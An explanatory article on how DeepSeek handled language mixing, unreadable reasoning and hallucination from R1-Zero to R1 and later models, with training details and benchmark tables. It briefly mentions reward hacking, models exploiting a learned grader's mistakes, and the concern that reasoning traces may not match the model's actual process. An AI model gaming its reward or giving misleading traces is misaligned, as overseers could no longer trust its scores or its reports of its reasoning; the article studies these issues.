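# How DeepSeek corrected language mixing, unreadable reasoning and hallucination from R1-Zero to its later models

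## The models and the faults in question

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models and publishes many of them for anyone to download. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, two models for mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. Both write out their reasoning before they answer. R1-Zero learned to do this by trial and error, using automatic scores and no worked examples from people. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 to correct those two faults, but R1 made up more information than DeepSeek's ordinary chat model when it summarized documents. DeepSeek presented a May 2025 update, R1-0528, as a remedy. Language mixing appeared again in a later model, V3.1, and needed another fix.

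DeepSeek published both R1-Zero and R1, along with a detailed account of how it trained each, so outsiders can compare the faulty model with its replacement.

### How these models learn

R1-Zero and R1 were both trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model is a neural network that engineers have trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. It can continue almost any passage, but it has not been trained to answer questions. Given "What is 17 × 6?", it may well carry on with "What is 18 × 6?", because school worksheets look like that. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text covered several languages, mainly English and Chinese, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes R1-Zero and R1.

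Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Engineers collect questions with the answers they want, for instance "What is 17 × 6?" followed by "17 × 6 = 102", and train the model to imitate the answers. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content, so SFT is a natural tool for changing how a model writes. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

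Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times (16 times, for R1-Zero) and each answer competes with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

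Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score, or reward, of answer *i*, while *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>G</sub>* in a group of *G* answers. *A<sub>i</sub>* is that answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to 17 × 6 are 102 and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the four right answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

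DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between "think" tags. Neither reward depended on the language of the reasoning or on whether a person could follow it. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so DeepSeek had good reason to want to remove the faults without losing that gain.

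The text between the tags is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the example, it might read "10 times 6 is 60, 7 times 6 is 42, together 102", and the model then gives its final answer, 102. Real traces are much longer. R1-Zero's grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) during training, and included reconsidered steps and alternative methods.

### Three faults

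Language mixing means using more than one language in a response, or using a language other than the one the user wrote in. For example, suppose a user asks in English what 17 × 6 is. A trace that begins "10 times 6 is 60" and continues "七乘六等于四十二" (seven times six is forty-two) mixes languages, even though the arithmetic is right and the final answer is just the number 102. DeepSeek-AI reported that R1-Zero did this occasionally. Language mixing is the easiest of the three faults to measure because a program can count the words in each language.

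Unreadable reasoning is more loosely defined and covers any trace that a person struggles to follow, whatever the language. For example, "20, 120, minus 18, ok" is a valid way to work out 17 × 6 (20 × 6 minus 3 × 6 is 102), but few readers would see that at a glance. The fault overlaps with language mixing, because someone who knows only one of the languages in a mixed trace can't follow all of it. But a trace entirely in English can also be confusing, and a bilingual reader may find a mixed one clear. DeepSeek-AI accordingly listed poor readability and language mixing as separate problems. Readability has no obvious unit of measurement, so outside researchers have resorted to having another language model grade the traces.

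In ordinary usage, hallucination means that a model makes something up. The word covers two different failures, and the significance of DeepSeek's claims depends on which one is meant.

A source hallucination is a statement in a summary or rewrite that the given document does not support. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a text that says "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969" but never names the astronauts. If the model writes that Apollo 11 landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on the Moon in July 1969, the added names are a source hallucination, even though they are correct.

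A factual hallucination is a false statement a model makes from memory when answering a question. For example, a user might ask when Apollo 11 landed, without supplying any text, and the model might answer "1970". Finding this error requires checking the answer against the world, whereas finding the other kind of hallucination requires checking it against the supplied document. The two checks can give different results. A summary that repeats a wrong date from its source passes the document check, but one that adds accurate facts missing from its source fails it.

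A model could therefore reduce one kind of hallucination but not the other. DeepSeek's reported 45–50% reduction for R1-0528 applies to rewriting and summarizing, so it covers only source hallucination. It is not evidence of how often the model gets a date wrong when answering a question without a source text.

### The releases

Four digits at the end of a DeepSeek model's name give the month and day, so R1-0528 is the version of 28 May. "Exp" marks an experimental model. In the V4 generation, Pro is the larger model and Flash the smaller, cheaper one. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* and the list of announcements beside its V3.2 release note (DeepSeek, 2025). A dash marks a release that DeepSeek promoted for other reasons, such as speed, price, coding or image input.

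| Release | Date | What it was | Fault DeepSeek said it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | General chat model, built on V3-Base | – |
| R1-Zero | 20 January 2025 | V3-Base after RL alone | – (its reasoning had the first two faults) |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | V3-Base after alternating SFT and RL | Language mixing, poor readability |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Update of the V3 chat model | – |
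| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Update of R1 | Hallucination |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode | – |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | Update of V3.1 | Language mixing, stray characters |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Trial of a cheaper way to process long texts | – |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Successor to V3.2-Exp; reasons while using tools | – |
| V4 preview | 24 April 2026 | Pro and Flash models for texts of up to a million tokens | – |
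| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash with new post-training | – |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August 2026 | Full release of V4-Pro | – |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 August 2026 | Experimental model that accepts images | – |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | First and smallest model of a new design | – |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Update of V4.1-Flash | – |

DeepSeek gives two dates for V3-0324, 24 March in its change log and 25 March in its list of announcements. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reported the name V4-Pro-0813 for the model that DeepSeek (2026) announced as V4-Pro, with better performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) as its main selling point. V4.1-Flash-1017 is the newest model on DeepSeek's list, although the latest entry, from 13 November 2026, concerns application services. TechNode's *DeepSeek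 releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) noted that the model builds on V4.1-Flash and does not start a new family.

DeepSeek seems to be preparing to release a larger V4.1-Pro. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a Chinese technology news report of 8 November, described the model as already in limited testing. The evidence was thin. A software developer had found that the V4-Pro service passed 32 of his 50 test tasks, up from 24 with the August version, and 快科技 inferred that DeepSeek had quietly swapped in the new model.

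Only three of the fifteen rows name a fault, and the wording gets vaguer after R1. For R1-0528, the *Change Log* entry has a heading about reduced hallucinations and one line saying the update "significantly suppressed" them, with no figure or definition. The Terminus entry is a little more concrete. It responds to user complaints about mixed Chinese and English and "occasional abnormal characters", and claims to have reduced both but not to have eliminated them. DeepSeek's later short announcements don't mention the three faults. The notes on V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek (2026) and on V4.1-Flash-1017 from DeepSeek (2026) cover architecture, larger-scale RL, cost and shorter outputs. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a company may stop mentioning a problem when it has solved it or when it has something better to advertise.

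The table does not show that DeepSeek has repeatedly put a new model behind an old name in its online service, where programmers request models by name. This makes measurements harder to compare. The name `deepseek-reasoner` first meant R1, then R1-0528, and from August 2025 the thinking mode of V3.1 and each of its successors. According to the *Change Log*, the name referred to six different models during 2025, so an undated test result for `deepseek-reasoner` could belong to any of them. The practice continued in 2026, when DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. Tests on downloaded copies do not have this problem.

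### What "corrected" can mean

A developer can make a fault disappear between one model and the next in several ways, and these support quite different conclusions.

DeepSeek may have trained the faulty model further, which is correction in the everyday sense because it removes the fault from the same network. If the fault does not return, DeepSeek has shown that training can undo a behavior that earlier training produced.

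A developer may also respond to such faults by going back to the base model and training it again with a different recipe, as DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek left R1-Zero as it was and trained V3-Base in a new sequence, which DeepSeek-AI describes as SFT on a few thousand readable traces, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. The paper calls the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. R1 is therefore evidence about whether a developer can prevent such faults or limit them during RL, but it does not show that DeepSeek could have corrected R1-Zero itself. People who say that DeepSeek "fixed" R1-Zero usually overlook this distinction.

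Or the developer may have left the model alone and filtered what users see. A chat service can hide the trace, translate it, or have a second model tidy it up before displaying it. The model still has the fault, and anyone who downloads its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, will encounter it. Filtering training data, by contrast, changes the model trained on that data. DeepSeek did this for R1 through rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the developer keeps the good ones as examples for the next round of SFT.

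For the later releases, it is often hard to tell which of these happened. The *Change Log* gives results for R1-0528 and V3.1-Terminus but no method. According to the log, V4-Flash-0731 kept the architecture and size of the preview and "was only re-post-trained". Post-training is everything that comes after the base model, so this could mean that DeepSeek trained the preview model further or started again from its base. V4.1-Flash is even less like a repair, because DeepSeek changed the architecture and the pre-training methods as well as the RL. If V4.1-Flash never mixes languages, any of those changes could be the cause.

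## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: why its reasoning mixed languages

R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base in a single stage of reinforcement learning (RL), so its faults have fewer possible causes than those of any later DeepSeek model. The base model may already have mixed languages, RL may have encouraged the mixing, or both. DeepSeek-AI tentatively attributed it to the base model's training data. Outside experiments suggest that the reward also contributed, although the most direct ones used much smaller models.

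### Training and reward

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for about 5.3 million answers in total. It wrote them at temperature 1, which means it picked each token at random according to the probabilities it had computed, so unlikely words appeared now and then. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. They were all in Chinese or English, according to the supplement to the paper's journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

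DeepSeek-AI put each question in a short template, which the paper prints in English. The template required reasoning between "think" tags, then an answer, and did not specify a language. DeepSeek-AI kept the instructions minimal to see how the model would develop without guidance on how to reason.

The scoring was just as simple. A program compared the final answer to each math problem with the known answer and ran solutions to programming problems against test cases. DeepSeek-AI decided against using another neural network as a grader because models in large-scale RL tend to exploit a grader's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The decision was reasonable, but it meant that nothing in the reasoning trace was checked except its tags.

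GRPO turns these scores into changes in the model by maximizing the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i\mid q)}$$

*q* is the question, *o<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *G* answers to it, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is that answer's advantage. The ratio *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's probability under the model in training (*π<sub>θ</sub>*) divided by its probability under the version that generated it (*π<sub>old</sub>*). Raising *ρ<sub>i</sub>* for answers with a positive advantage or lowering it for answers with a negative one increases the total. The clip function removes the incentive to move the ratio more than *ε* away from 1 in a single update. The last term is a penalty,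 with strength *β*, for moving away from a reference model, *π<sub>ref</sub>*.

Suppose that each reward is worth one point and the model answers a Chinese question four times. Three answers are right and one is wrong, but all four have their tags in place, so they earn 2, 2, 2 and 1. Two of the right answers reason entirely in Chinese, while the third slips into English halfway through. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation about 0.433, which gives:

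$$A_1=A_2=A_3=\frac{2-1.75}{0.433}\approx +0.58,\qquad A_4=\frac{1-1.75}{0.433}\approx -1.73$$

The mixed answer has the same advantage as the two clean ones. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training makes the switch into English more likely along with the correct working. If the mixed answer had been the wrong one, training would have made the switch less likely, but only because the answer was wrong.

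Over many questions, the effect on language mixing therefore depends on whether mixed answers are right more often than the rest. In a group of 16 answers with eight right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If four answers mix languages and two of those are right, their advantages cancel out. If three of the four are right, the mixed answers average +0.5 and the other twelve about −0.17, so mixing becomes more common.

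DeepSeek-AI penalized R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, which might have preserved the base model's habits. But it set the penalty's weight, *β*, at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepSeek-AI explained in the *Nature* supplement that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, so it updated the reference to balance exploration against stability. A gradual change in language could therefore incur little penalty within 400 steps and still accumulate over 26 such periods.

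### What DeepSeek reported

The reward did what DeepSeek-AI designed it to do. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Its final 77.9% on the 2024 AIME was about twice the average human competitor's 37.8%. (DeepSeek-AI's first version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%, which is why older accounts differ.)

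DeepSeek-AI noted that R1-Zero's responses were hard to read, could mix languages within a single response, and sometimes lacked the formatting that would make an answer stand out. R1-Zero also tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, which DeepSeek-AI considered less engaging for users than "I". The summary after the reasoning gave only the final answer, so a reader who couldn't follow the reasoning had no other explanation.

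The best-known excerpt in *DeepSeek-R1* is entirely in English, so it doesn't illustrate the mixing. It shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the first step. The prose is odd, but a reader with some algebra can follow it.

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a rate of language mixing for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI did count other words during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, while a list of ten words associated with checking and doubt became five to seven times as frequent. A similar count of Chinese and English words would have shown whether mixing grew during RL or was there from the start. The closest substitute is a curve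 for a far smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, showing that its language consistency fell during RL without a reward for consistency. Mixing was evidently common enough that DeepSeek-AI filtered it out when reusing R1-Zero's answers as training data, but we can't tell from the use of a filter how many answers were removed.

### What outsiders found

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of puzzles meant to be unlike anything a model has memorized, tested R1-Zero within days of its release. The foundation's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reported "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's answers. R1-Zero solved 14% of the puzzles and R1 solved 15.8%, though R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with R1's 6,000.

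ARC Prize acknowledged that other users had confirmed DeepSeek's description, and noted that its own puzzles resembled the mathematics and programming on which R1-Zero had trained. It concluded that a model doesn't need supervised examples to reason legibly where a program can check the answers. One benchmark is weak support for that conclusion, particularly as ARC Prize did not publish a count of language switches, which can occur even in a coherent trace.

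Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, did count them. They gave several models 500 mathematics problems in both English and Chinese versions. A program stripped out formulas and other notation that belongs to neither language, then recorded every change between Chinese characters and English words. R1-Zero never switched on the English versions. The results for the Chinese versions were:

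| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

On the first two measures, R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, the model DeepSeek trained to correct the problem. Li and colleagues noted that this contradicts DeepSeek's account. However, R1-Zero's share of tokens in the wrong language, shown in the last column, was more than twice R1's. Affected R1-Zero answers averaged about two switches each, enough to change into English and back once, while affected R1 answers averaged about 16. Which model looks worse depends on whether a reader minds a few long passages in the wrong language more than many short ones.

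The test probably understates how much mixing users saw. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token, and suggested that this might explain the discrepancy. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of switching language at each token. Greedy decoding would never produce a switch, because some other token is always more likely. With random sampling at temperature 1, a 2,000-token answer would have an 86% chance of containing at least one switch. DeepSeek-AI avoided greedy decoding in its own tests because it made long answers more repetitive and scores less stable.

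The absence of switches on English prompts still suggests that people who used R1-Zero in English saw it mix languages much less often than people who used it in Chinese. This would fit ARC Prize's experience if the foundation prompted in English.

### Possible causes

DeepSeek-AI wrote in the *Nature* supplement that V3-Base's training data, which is mostly Chinese and English, "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward favored consistency. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* presented bilingual training as the cause without the "might". Bilingual training must be part of the cause, since a model can't switch into a language it has never learned. But DeepSeek built V3 on the same base, and V3 wrote only 0.08% of its tokens outside the prompt's language in the test above, so the data can't explain why R1-Zero's share was ten times as high.

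A more likely reason for that gap is that R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li and colleagues noted that SFT examples are mostly in a single language, and that later training on human preferences also rewards keeping to one language. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the share of Chinese problems with a language switch fell from 14.8% in the base model to 8.8% after such training. R1-Zero may simply have kept the mixing that this training reduces in other chat models. The researchers discounted the 32.2% figure for V3-Base, which would imply that RL reduced the mixing, because the base model often rambled into irrelevant text and failed to stop.

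If RL did increase the mixing, it could have done so in two main ways. One is drift, since the reward ignored language and the model's use of languages could change by chance. Drift alone would not favor more mixing over less, and it should be unrelated to accuracy. The other is that mixed answers were correct more often, in which case GRPO would have reinforced mixing, as it reinforces anything that accompanies correct answers.

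*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) gives a clear example of the second process, using GRPO training on school arithmetic problems translated into other languages, with a reward only for correct answers. A small Llama model trained on the Ukrainian problems began by reasoning in Ukrainian. Between roughly steps 100 and 250, it switched abruptly to English, and its accuracy jumped over the same period. By the end, only 0.3% of the words in its traces on the test problems were Ukrainian, and its accuracy had risen by 17 percentage points to 70.9%. The researchers traced the switch to occasional English attempts that succeeded more often than the Ukrainian ones and so earned positive advantages.

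The models drifted much less when they already knew the language of the questions well. On Chinese problems, the Llama model and a small Qwen model both kept more than 92% of their words in Chinese. V3-Base also had plenty of Chinese in its training data, which is a reason to expect little drift in R1-Zero. Two other findings are reasons to expect more. Adding harder problems to the Qwen model's Korean training cut the Korean share of its words from 94% to 14.5% on the arithmetic test, and R1-Zero trained on problems up to the level of international olympiads. The Llama model also stopped using Ukrainian when it generated its training answers at temperature 1, the setting DeepSeek-AI used. At 0.8, it kept about 81% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy was about five points lower.

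The comparison with R1-Zero is limited because English replaced another language almost entirely in the Llama model's traces, whereas DeepSeek-AI described two languages within the same response. A strong preference for English would eventually remove that mixing, so R1-Zero's fault is more consistent with both languages working well enough that training eliminated neither.

Li and colleagues measured mixing within answers more directly, using saved versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. The share of answers that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 66% at step 400 and 100% at step 1,800. At step 400, mixed answers scored 0.52 on average, against 0.39 for answers in one language, so GRPO would tend to favor them. By step 1,200, mixed answers scored lower, at 0.56 against 0.61, yet mixing kept rising. This reversal may be noise. The reported percentages are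 all multiples of 1/64, which suggests samples as small as 64 answers, and only nine answers in a sample of that size would have been in one language at step 1,200.

Switching languages could plausibly help. In traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Chinese-English reasoning model, the researchers found English words that were shorter or more precise than their Chinese equivalents. For instance, "undefined" takes one token, while either Chinese alternative takes two and can be ambiguous. They also found that the model changed language altogether when it was stuck, but often still didn't reach the right answer. Forcing it to stay in Chinese lowered its accuracy on one set of Chinese-language problems and raised it on another.

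Li and colleagues called their claim that RL promotes mixing preliminary, because most of the models they compared had also gone through other kinds of training. R1-Zero had not, but nobody has published the test that would settle why it mixed languages, a comparison of its mixed and single-language answers to the same questions at successive points in its training. If R1-Zero mixed languages only because nothing discouraged it, DeepSeek could stop the mixing without losing accuracy. If the mixed answers were more often right, discouraging them would sacrifice some correct answers for readability.

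## Supervised examples: the first correction in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI first addressed R1-Zero's faults by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, which it called cold-start data. It did this before any reinforcement learning (RL), so that RL would start from a model that already wrote clearly and kept to one language. Many of the traces began as R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek-AI filtered, translated and rewrote. A much larger round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed later in R1's training.

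### How DeepSeek made the cold-start data

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek-AI gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions. R1-Zero answered each one several times at temperature 1.0, which gave the developers a range of attempts to choose from.

DeepSeek-AI kept an attempt only if its final answer was correct and its format was readable. A program checked the mathematical answers against the known ones. For programming, DeepSeek-AI collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two competition websites. The sites don't publish their test cases, so an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek-AI used correct submissions to remove invalid test cases, then kept those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. Its readability checks were much cruder and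 included rules to detect repetition and mixed languages.

The chat model DeepSeek-V3 then revised the remaining traces. One of its instructions was to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." This could correct traces written entirely in the wrong language, which a filter for mixed languages would miss. For example, if R1-Zero answered the English question "What is 17 × 6?" with "十乘六等于六十，七乘六等于四十二，一共一百零二", the filter would keep the trace, and V3 would translate it as "Ten times six is sixty, seven times six is forty-two, 102 in total." DeepSeek-AI described the translation as its way of resolving language mixing, so some mixed traces probably passed the filter too.

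Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style, so the example above might become "I need to work out 17 × 6. Let me split 17 into 10 and 7. Ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, so that makes 102." DeepSeek-AI put the rewritten traces into a prompt as examples, and a language model rewrote more traces in the same style. People then checked all of its output. The supplement describes this rewriting before it describes the sampling and translation, so the steps may have overlapped.

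DeepSeek-AI preferred first-person traces that began by making sense of the problem and went on to detailed reasoning, with reflection and checking. Because R1-Zero had given only the final answer after its reasoning, V3 also wrote a short solution to follow each trace, so a user who skipped the trace would still get an explanation. DeepSeek-AI prompted V3 to stay faithful to the trace, add no reasoning steps of its own and use the language of the question.

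For very simple sums, V3 wrote the traces itself, prompted with brief examples such as 5 + 4. DeepSeek-AI wanted these answers to stay concise and reported that the finished R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1.

The proportions of this mixture are unknown. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early outside analysis of R1, noted that DeepSeek had reported using "thousands" of examples but had not disclosed their exact composition. The supplement later gave the recipe, but not the number of traces or the share that people rewrote by hand.

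### Why DeepSeek chose a conversational style

DeepSeek-AI called its motive for creating cold-start data "primarily product-driven". It said that users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging, and that mixed languages make responses harder to understand. The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* also gave more technical reasons. DeepSeek-AI expected cold-start data to avoid an unstable early phase of RL, and reported that a pattern designed by people had led to better performance than R1-Zero's. A style chosen to please users need not be the best one for solving problems, and DeepSeek-AI conceded that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential that current human habits of thought would limit.

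DeepSeek-AI also warned that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and attributed R1's vivid way of reasoning mainly to its own engineering choices, not to human-like intelligence. One of the SFT examples in the supplement contains the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." When R1 writes something similar, a reader can't infer that it has paused to think, because DeepSeek-AI trained it to imitate text containing such phrases.

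Peer review may have influenced the warning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after reviewers commented on them. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that laypeople may assume a model that gets the right answer must have followed the right process. He doubted that the words in a trace correspond to a step-by-step solution.

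If Kambhampati is right, a more readable trace could make users more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. Readability helps a user catch an error only if the error is visible in the trace. *Critical or Compliant* (2025), a paper on how people respond to models' explanations, notes that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when the explanations are wrong.

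### The second supervised round

After the cold-start SFT, DeepSeek-AI trained the model with RL on mathematics, programming, science and logic. During this stage the traces often mixed languages, particularly when the questions came in several languages. The few thousand clean examples used in SFT had evidently not been enough to keep the model to one language, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward for language consistency.

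Some unreadable output remained even after that stage. DeepSeek-AI called the model's responses "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" when explaining how it selected data for the second supervised round. It used rejection sampling, keeping only correct answers and discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. For questions that a simple program couldn't score, V3 compared the response with a reference answer.

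These filters are easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of traces, but they only approximate readability. A trace can use one language and short paragraphs and still skip a step the reader needs.

DeepSeek-AI added about 200,000 samples on other subjects, such as writing, factual questions, translation and the model's own identity. It reused part of V3's fine-tuning data and had V3 write reasoning for some tasks, though not for simple messages like "hello". It asked V3 to use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting and, most importantly, to begin by considering who the user was and what they needed. Human annotators checked the results for accuracy.

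The exact counts in the *Nature* supplement differ a little from the rounded ones:

| Subject | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

General samples make up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the text because they are much shorter. Most of the text the model imitated in this round was therefore long mathematical and programming work that an earlier version of R1 had written and DeepSeek-AI had filtered.

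### A restart from the base model

DeepSeek-AI applied both rounds of SFT to DeepSeek-V3-Base. It did not continue training R1-Zero in the first round, and in the second it set aside the weights of the model that had just gone through cold-start SFT and RL. The sequence was:

| Model | Starting weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on reasoning problems |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on the cold-start data |
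| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning problems, with the language-consistency reward |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning problems and general requests |

R1's weights therefore come from V3-Base through Dev3 alone. R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev2 contributed only text, directly or indirectly. R1-Zero generated raw material for the cold-start data, which influenced Dev1 and, through it, Dev2. Dev2 then generated the reasoning samples for Dev3. DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 samples, a process it called distillation. Dev3 was trained on Dev2's samples in much the same way, except that both models had the same base model.

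R1-Zero kept its faults, but DeepSeek-AI showed that a faulty model can provide good training material if someone selects and edits its output. This is arguably more useful to a developer than a repair. Habits that don't appear in the selected text are unlikely to pass to the next model, but filters can miss a habit, and RL can produce it again. Either could help explain the language switches that Li and colleagues found in R1's answers to Chinese mathematics problems, even though DeepSeek-AI had filtered out mixed-language traces twice.

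The restart took less than half as many GPU hours as training R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI reported 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for R1. At its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the data cost $10,000 and R1's training $82,000. These figures cover only computing, not the annotators' pay.

### Scores at each stage

DeepSeek-AI tested all five models on the same benchmarks and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Higher scores are better, and all except the Codeforces rating are on a scale of 0 to 100.

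| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 85.6 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| DROP (reasoning over documents) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
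| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| FRAMES (reasoning over documents) | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
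| Codeforces (competition programming), percentile | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Codeforces (competition programming), rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
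| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| CLUEWSC (Chinese language) | 93.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| C-Eval (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts, in Chinese) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, but 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO, which are both mathematics competitions. RL had left R1-Zero worse at following instructions than V3-Base, which scored 58.6 on IF-Eval. Dev1, trained on a few thousand supervised examples, scored higher than both.

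DeepSeek-AI blamed Dev1's weaker mathematics on the small size of the cold-start dataset. This is plausible, because if the dataset had 5,000 examples, three passes in batches of 128 would take only about 120 updates, whereas R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of RL. But comparing Dev1's score with R1-Zero's makes the cold start look more damaging than it was. Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not R1-Zero, and V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. From that starting point, the cold-start data raised accuracy by about 43 points.

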